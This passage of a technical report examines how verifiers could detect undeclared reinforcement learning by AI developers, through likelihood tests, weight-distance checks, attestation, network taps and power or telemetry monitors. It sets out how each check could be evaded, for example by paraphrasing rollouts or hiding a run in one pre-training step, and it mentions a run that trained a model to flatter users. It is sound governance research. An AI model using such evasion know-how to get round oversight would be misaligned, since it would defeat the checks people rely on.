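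The researchers tested DIBA on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters that they had trained on competition mathematics. It scored a randomly chosen training prompt higher than an unused one 71 to 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Standard membership tests, which look for memorized text, reached at most 65%. When limited to one false alarm per thousand unused prompts, DIBA detected 7 to 15% of the training prompts. DIBA did little better than guessing on problems that the model could already solve every time, where equal rewards leave GRPO almost nothing to learn from.

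These error rates are too high for accusations about single prompts, but a verifier could test a whole collection. It could compare 100 prompts from a suspicious collection with 100 similar ones that the developer can't have used. If the developer used neither set, a prompt from the first would outscore one from the second about 50% of the time, give or take 4 percentage points. A result of 75% would be strong evidence that the developer trained on the first set. This could help where the transcript lists no rollouts, since the test needs only the checkpoints before and after a segment and a list of likely prompts.

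The auditor in these experiments already knew that the developer had used reinforcement learning, so the experiments don't show whether supervised training on solutions to the same problems would look different. The classifier also has to be trained on examples from a similar run, and it performed much worse when that run had used a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

### False alarms

Legitimate synthetic data are the most likely cause of false alarms. A developer may have generated text with the starting model before the run, which the previous section would count as fixed data. Early in the run, the current model is almost the same as the starting model, and the test can't tell them apart. Telling them apart becomes easier as training continues. If neighbouring versions differ by 0.0001 nats per token and the updates move the model in unrelated directions, the divergence from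 the starting model grows roughly in proportion to the number of updates. After 100 updates it would be 0.01 nats per token, so 1,000 tokens would give 10 nats of evidence. For the early batches, a hash of the text dated from before the run is better evidence than any statistic.

Text from an earlier release of the model can cause the same confusion. The verifier should include that release among the alternatives, which requires access to its weights.

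A model may also have memorized a human text, such as a famous speech or a common software licence. It then gives nearly every token a probability close to 1, so both surprise and entropy are close to zero, and the text looks like something the model wrote. The verifier can exclude passages with very low entropy, which contain little evidence anyway.

If the test wrongly flags 1% of batches, a run with 18,000 steps would produce about 180 false alarms. The verifier should therefore treat a flagged batch as a reason to ask where the text came from. A developer who took the text from a website or a book can usually show the original.

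### Misses

A developer can have another model paraphrase the rollouts before training on them. Radvand and colleagues tested paraphrasing and synonym replacement on a collection of about six million texts, using a small substitute model to calculate the probabilities. At a 5% false alarm rate, they detected 82.5% of the unchanged machine texts, 74% after paraphrasing and 49% after synonym replacement. These figures are too optimistic for a transcript, because the experiment only had to separate machine text from human text. A paraphrase by another model is still machine text, but its probabilities largely reflect the second model. Rewriting has a drawback for the developer, since the text is no longer on-policy.

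The developer could secretly train a second copy of the model, a sibling, and use its rollouts. If the two models remain similar, the text will look as if the declared model wrote it, and the test will still flag it. If they have diverged, the ratio will favour the sibling, but only a verifier with the sibling's weights can calculate it.

A verifier who doesn't know the sampling settings can misjudge where the text came from. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes them to about 0.988 and 0.012. The average surprise under the original probabilities then falls to 0.13 nats, well below their entropy of 0.325, so a test that requires the two to match would wrongly conclude that the text came from another source. The verifier can repeat the calculation for a range of temperatures, but each additional temperature makes text from other sources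 more likely to fit. In the experiments with the substitute model, a penalty on repeated words reduced the detection rate for one group of chat models from 98% to 62%.

A hidden prompt causes a similar problem. If the developer generated the text with long instructions and left them out of the transcript, the verifier will calculate the wrong probabilities, especially for the first tokens.

**Mixed text.** An agent's rollout consists largely of tool replies that the model did not write, and a developer can scatter a few rollouts among thousands of ordinary documents. The verifier therefore has to score each document, and preferably each passage, separately, as with declared rollouts. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) applies a surprise test to single sentences to find edits. But short passages contain less evidence, so the verifier has to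 accept more errors or recognize only sources that differ clearly from the model.

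## Proving a declared run versus ruling out an undeclared one

All the checks so far work on material that the developer hands over. A likelihood test can flag a rollout in the recorded training text, but not one that the developer left out of the record. How much this matters depends on whether the developer claims that it ran certain training steps, that no reinforcement learning went into a particular model, or that it has done no reinforcement learning at all.

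| Claim | What it asserts | What the verifier needs | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| We executed these steps | A run matching the record took place | The transcript, and replay of enough steps | Recorded steps that fail replay |
| These deployed weights have no reinforcement learning in their history | No such training took place anywhere on the path to these weights | An unbroken chain from random weights to the deployed ones, and assurance that no other chain leads there | One reinforcement learning update on that path |
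| We did no reinforcement learning anywhere | No such run exists on any machine the developer can use | An account of all the developer's computing power, including any it might hide | One run on any machine |

A developer can prove that it ran certain steps by producing evidence of them. The claims about the weights and about the developer are that something does not exist, so more records help only if the verifier knows they are complete. Receipts, for example, can prove that someone never bought wine only if they include every purchase.

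Spot checks are also weaker evidence when a developer denies having done undeclared training. Choi and colleagues accept that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a forgery that differs from the truth in only a few data points. That is tolerable when a developer wants credit for a run, but in the earlier example, 44 steps were enough to teach a model to flatter its users. If a developer hid those steps in an 18,000-step run, the verifier would have to replay about 1,200 random steps for a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

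### The history of one set of weights

The argument that a model has no reinforcement learning in its history needs five premises:

1. The deployed weights are identical to the last checkpoint in the record.
2. Every checkpoint follows from the one before it by the recorded steps.
3. The first checkpoint contains random numbers that the developer did not choose.
4. None of the recorded steps is reinforcement learning.
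5. Nobody can feasibly find a different history that ends in the same weights.

The first four premises establish that a training history without reinforcement learning leads to these weights, but not that the developer followed that history. The developer could have obtained the weights by reinforcement learning and constructed a supervised history afterwards. Only the fifth premise, uniqueness, rules this out.

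Uniqueness is easier to defend here than for a declared reinforcement learning run, because a developer who claims to have used only fixed data can commit to every dataset in advance. The defence is still weakest for fine-tuning, where the developer already knows the starting weights. Even a perfect chain covers only the weights, so it would not reveal that a model trained by reinforcement learning wrote the training text.

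To rule out reinforcement learning before the declared start, the chain of training records has to go back to the model's randomly initialized weights, as it does for proving a declared run. Developers who start from another company's model, as INTELLECT-2's did, would need that company's training records.

A developer can hand over a truthful record of a training run, then train the model further after the declared end and deploy the result. The record would not show this, so the verifier has to compare the last recorded checkpoint with the weights in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected mode of the chip that runs only approved code, to confirm that the weights match. It warns that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. The comparison also has to cover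 any small add-on weights that the developer loads alongside the main model. If the developer converts the weights to a more compact format for deployment, their hash changes, so the record has to include the conversion.

**A change smaller than the tolerance.** If replay is not exact, the verifier accepts small differences between checkpoints, and reinforcement learning makes only small changes to the weights. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured how far each stage of training moved the weights of several published models. The table gives each distance as a share of the norm (overall size) of the weight vector.

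| Stage | Distance moved |
|---|---|
| Long stretches of pre-training, Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters | 37–38% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, same model | 15–16% |
| Reinforcement learning directly after pre-training, same model | 0.064–0.15% |
| Reinforcement learning as the last stage, OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters | 0.053% |

Suppose a developer adds a secret reinforcement learning run to the end of a pre-training segment. The segment moves the weights by 37%, and the secret run moves them by 0.1%. The reproduction error, relative to the distance the weights moved, is about 0.003. If the same run is added to a fine-tuning segment that moves the weights by 15%, the error is about 0.007. Even a tolerance of 0.01 would let both pass.

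Shorter segments help, but perhaps not enough. In Shiromani's measurements, 30,000 steps of pre-training moved the weights by about 10%, and the distance grew roughly as the number of steps to the power of 0.35 to 0.42. If that trend held down to a single step, that step would move the weights by 0.13 to 0.27%, at least as far as most of the complete reinforcement learning runs in the table. This extrapolation is rough, but learning rates support it, since pre-training commonly uses rates hundreds of times higher than INTELLECT-2's. A search for unusually large weight changes could therefore miss an entire reinforcement learning run hidden in one step of pre-training.

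Other studies also found small changes. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed the weights of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters far less in total than supervised fine-tuning did. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that at least 68.5% of the weights in a range of published models, all in the 16-bit bfloat16 format, stayed exactly the same. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found few changed weights whichever reinforcement learning algorithm the developers had used. In one supervised model, only 2.8% of the weights stayed the same.

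These counts depend heavily on the number format. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a 30-billion-parameter model before and after individual weight updates. Only 0.6 to 0.7% of the bfloat16 weights changed, but more than 99% of the 32-bit master copies did, because most of the changes were small enough to be lost in rounding. A verifier that has to use a tolerance should therefore ask for the 32-bit weights, which show more of the changes. A verifier that compares hashes doesn't need them, because one changed weight is enough to change the hash, and even in an 8-bit format about 20 million weights (0.07%) changed per update.

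Sparse weight changes are not unique to reinforcement learning. Shiromani found that training directly in bfloat16, without a 32-bit copy of the weights, left 36 to 99% of them unchanged in supervised fine-tuning and preference training too.

If exact replay is impossible, the verifier could compare the checkpoints' outputs instead of the distance between their weights. Shiromani used the KL divergence to compare how much each training stage and random weight changes of the same size altered the model's next-token probabilities. The divergence from reinforcement learning was 388 to 1,508 times as large as that from random changes. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so a random change would have to be 20 to 39 times larger to match. If honest rounding errors behave like random changes, a limit on the difference in outputs would expose hidden reinforcement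 learning much better than a limit on distance. That assumption would need to be checked first, because Shiromani did not test replay errors. The gradient comparison in *OVIG* works on a similar principle.

Exact replay removes the tolerance, but an honest record can still fail because chips occasionally make errors that no one notices. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would contain 100 to 1,000 of these errors, each of which could cause a mismatch. A developer might pass off a deliberate change as one of them. The researchers list telling the two apart as an open problem.

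### Claims that run alongside the training

The zero-knowledge design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues includes a way to enforce limits during a run, which they call ex-ante attestation. Before training starts, the developer publishes a list of claims and includes its hash in the initial commitment. The claims can be of three kinds:

- **Compute.** The run will use no more than a stated number of operations, tokens or GPU-hours.
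- **Procedure.** The run will follow a stated regime, for example one without a reinforcement learning phase.
- **Data.** A public classifier will flag no more than a stated share of the dataset.

For compute, each step's proof carries a running total:

$$F(t) = F(t-1) + F_{\text{step}}(t), \qquad F(t) \le F_{\max}$$

If the limit allows 1,000 equal steps, the developer can't produce a valid proof for step 1,001. Enforcing the limit takes one addition and one comparison per step. To check the training procedure, the developer proves facts about the structure of the committed description of the training step. The auditor can learn, without seeing the description, that it contains no reinforcement learning. To check the data, the developer opens random entries of the committed dataset and proves what the classifier returned for each.

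An attestation that a run included no reinforcement learning covers only the run the developer committed to. The auditor checks the arithmetic of only a sample of steps, so it can miss violations in the rest. The design so far also covers only pre-training, where reinforcement learning is least likely, because developers normally do it afterwards. The attestation would still be a useful starting point, since every later version of the model descends from a pre-training run. To certify a deployed model, the developer would need the same kind of proof for every later stage. To certify the whole company, it would also need evidence about machines that no commitment covers.

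### Accounting for a whole developer

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of an AI agreement into four subgoals. Two concern declared work:

- **1A:** the developer produced its models and their outputs as claimed.
- **1B:** the declared models, data and code have the required properties.

The other two concern undeclared work:

- **2A:** the declarations account for all use of the known data centres.
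- **2B:** nobody has hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could serve for a violation.

Training transcripts contribute mainly to 1A and 1B. A developer's claim to have done no reinforcement learning anywhere requires all four.

For known data centres, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier checks the entries. The operator then argues that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. This works best when the forbidden activity is large. A data centre with 10,000 GPUs has 7.2 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can account for 99% of them, 72,000 remain, which is far too few to pre-train a leading model but more than the 61,440 that the *Qwen-CUA* run used to train an agent to use a computer.

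Cankaya and colleagues propose a network tap that would hash all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, so that an auditor could later ask to see randomly chosen records. It would also overwrite the parts of messages, including their timing, that could carry hidden signals. The tap is mainly meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving, and it does not directly prevent the work itself. It relies on guards or cameras to ensure that no other cable leaves the building. If a developer served a secretly trained model to customers through a tapped link, an auditor could expose it by regenerating some of the recorded answers with the declared weights.

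When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and their power use rises and falls with this cycle. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a power meter on a data centre that had declared inference, the ordinary use of finished models. With at most 1% false alarms, their method detected at least 96% of five-minute samples of training. The strongest disguise they tried hid up to 73% of the samples, but over a full day the method detected at least 87% of the disguised runs, and the disguise nearly doubled the compute that training needed. The researchers had no measurements from a real facility, and permitted fine-tuning would also set off the alarm.

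**Chip telemetry.** GPUs report their temperature, memory use and power draw. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine such readings once a second during 1,404 test runs on nine types of GPU. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It detected 43 to 87% of the training runs that used the hardest disguises, which it had not been trained on. The method works only if the chips' owner can't falsify the readings.

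A monitor can also learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, did this with a probe on one GPU's power cable. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of hidden-training samples and caught all 188 episodes that Kimpson had mixed into declared inference, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used a model with only 168 million parameters. A corrupted reference recording of permitted work can cause the monitor to miss training without any sign of a fault.

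### Rollouts look like ordinary use

All three of these monitors treat inference as ordinary use, but generating rollouts is inference. An actor in a reinforcement learning run does the same calculations as a server answering customers, so a monitor that separates training from inference can detect only the learner. In the INTELLECT-3 run, 44 of the 60 machines generated text, so even a monitor that made this distinction perfectly would have marked almost three quarters of the machines as ordinary use.

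Even the learner may not look like the training in these experiments. Kimpson and colleagues search for a cycle that repeats between 0.3 and 1.7 times a second, whereas a step of INTELLECT-3 took about 25 minutes. Each step consists of many smaller calculations, which may have a faster rhythm, but the simulations did not include this case. Rahman and Tajdari's training runs included supervised training, distributed training, fine-tuning and disguised versions of training, but had no category for reinforcement learning.

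Limits on network speed have a similar weakness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with outside connections fast enough for text but too slow for the gradients that distributed training exchanges. In reinforcement learning, actors mostly send text, but they also need new weights from the learner. A full copy of the weights for a 30-billion-parameter model is about 60 gigabytes. Hu and colleagues sent only the weights that had changed and compressed them, which reduced the transfer by a factor of 60 to 101, to a gigabyte or less per update. The small changes that make reinforcement learning hard to see in a checkpoint also make it easier to spread across separate groups of chips.

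Frequent weight changes could also reveal a run. A server for customers can keep the same weights for weeks, while an actor receives new ones after every few training updates. A monitor could detect this by recording when the weights on each inference machine change, without classifying the calculations. The tap that Cankaya and colleagues designed sits at the edge of the data centre, so it would miss these transfers if the actors and learner are in the same building. The team is also working on taps for the internal links.

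### Finding chips that nobody declared

For subgoal 2B, the verifier has to find machines before it can monitor them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 leading GPUs. The 512 GPUs of the *Qwen-CUA* run would draw about a twentieth of that power. Public sources are incomplete too. The research organisation Epoch AI has located facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It could name the owners of many more chips, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

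Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to be able to control the facilities they know about, since they can shut one down if all else fails. They also think tracking new chips is feasible, because so few factories make them. But they argue that finding existing hidden chips will become intractable as the computing power needed for a violation falls.

### Whether layers of evidence can be enough

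Baker and colleagues are more optimistic. They describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They conclude that states could eventually become confident in one another's compliance, because a violator would have to evade every layer. But they say the technical layers can probably be circumvented until research makes substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also gives a hopeful assessment, provided that governments are willing to allow physical inspections, although most of the mechanisms it describes need years of development.

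*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones treaties need most, including cryptographic proofs of training and meters built into chips, are the least mature. It cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy in sufficient numbers. By then, chip production may have spread to more countries, which would make it harder to control.

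The case for layers is weaker for reinforcement learning because the technical layers could all fail for the same reason. If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, at least one would catch it 98% of the time. But if the three technical layers all misclassify rollouts as serving customers and the learner as permitted fine-tuning, only the three human layers remain, and the figure falls to 88%. Even that may be too high, since a small run involves few people who could report it.

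Much of the disagreement is about scale. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Using two thousand chips for two months takes about 2.9 million GPU-hours, nearly 50 times as much as the *Qwen-CUA* run. Layered evidence might one day support a claim that a developer did no reinforcement learning on that scale. No current method can support the claim that it did none at all, so an agreement would have to state how large a run the verifier must be able to exclude.
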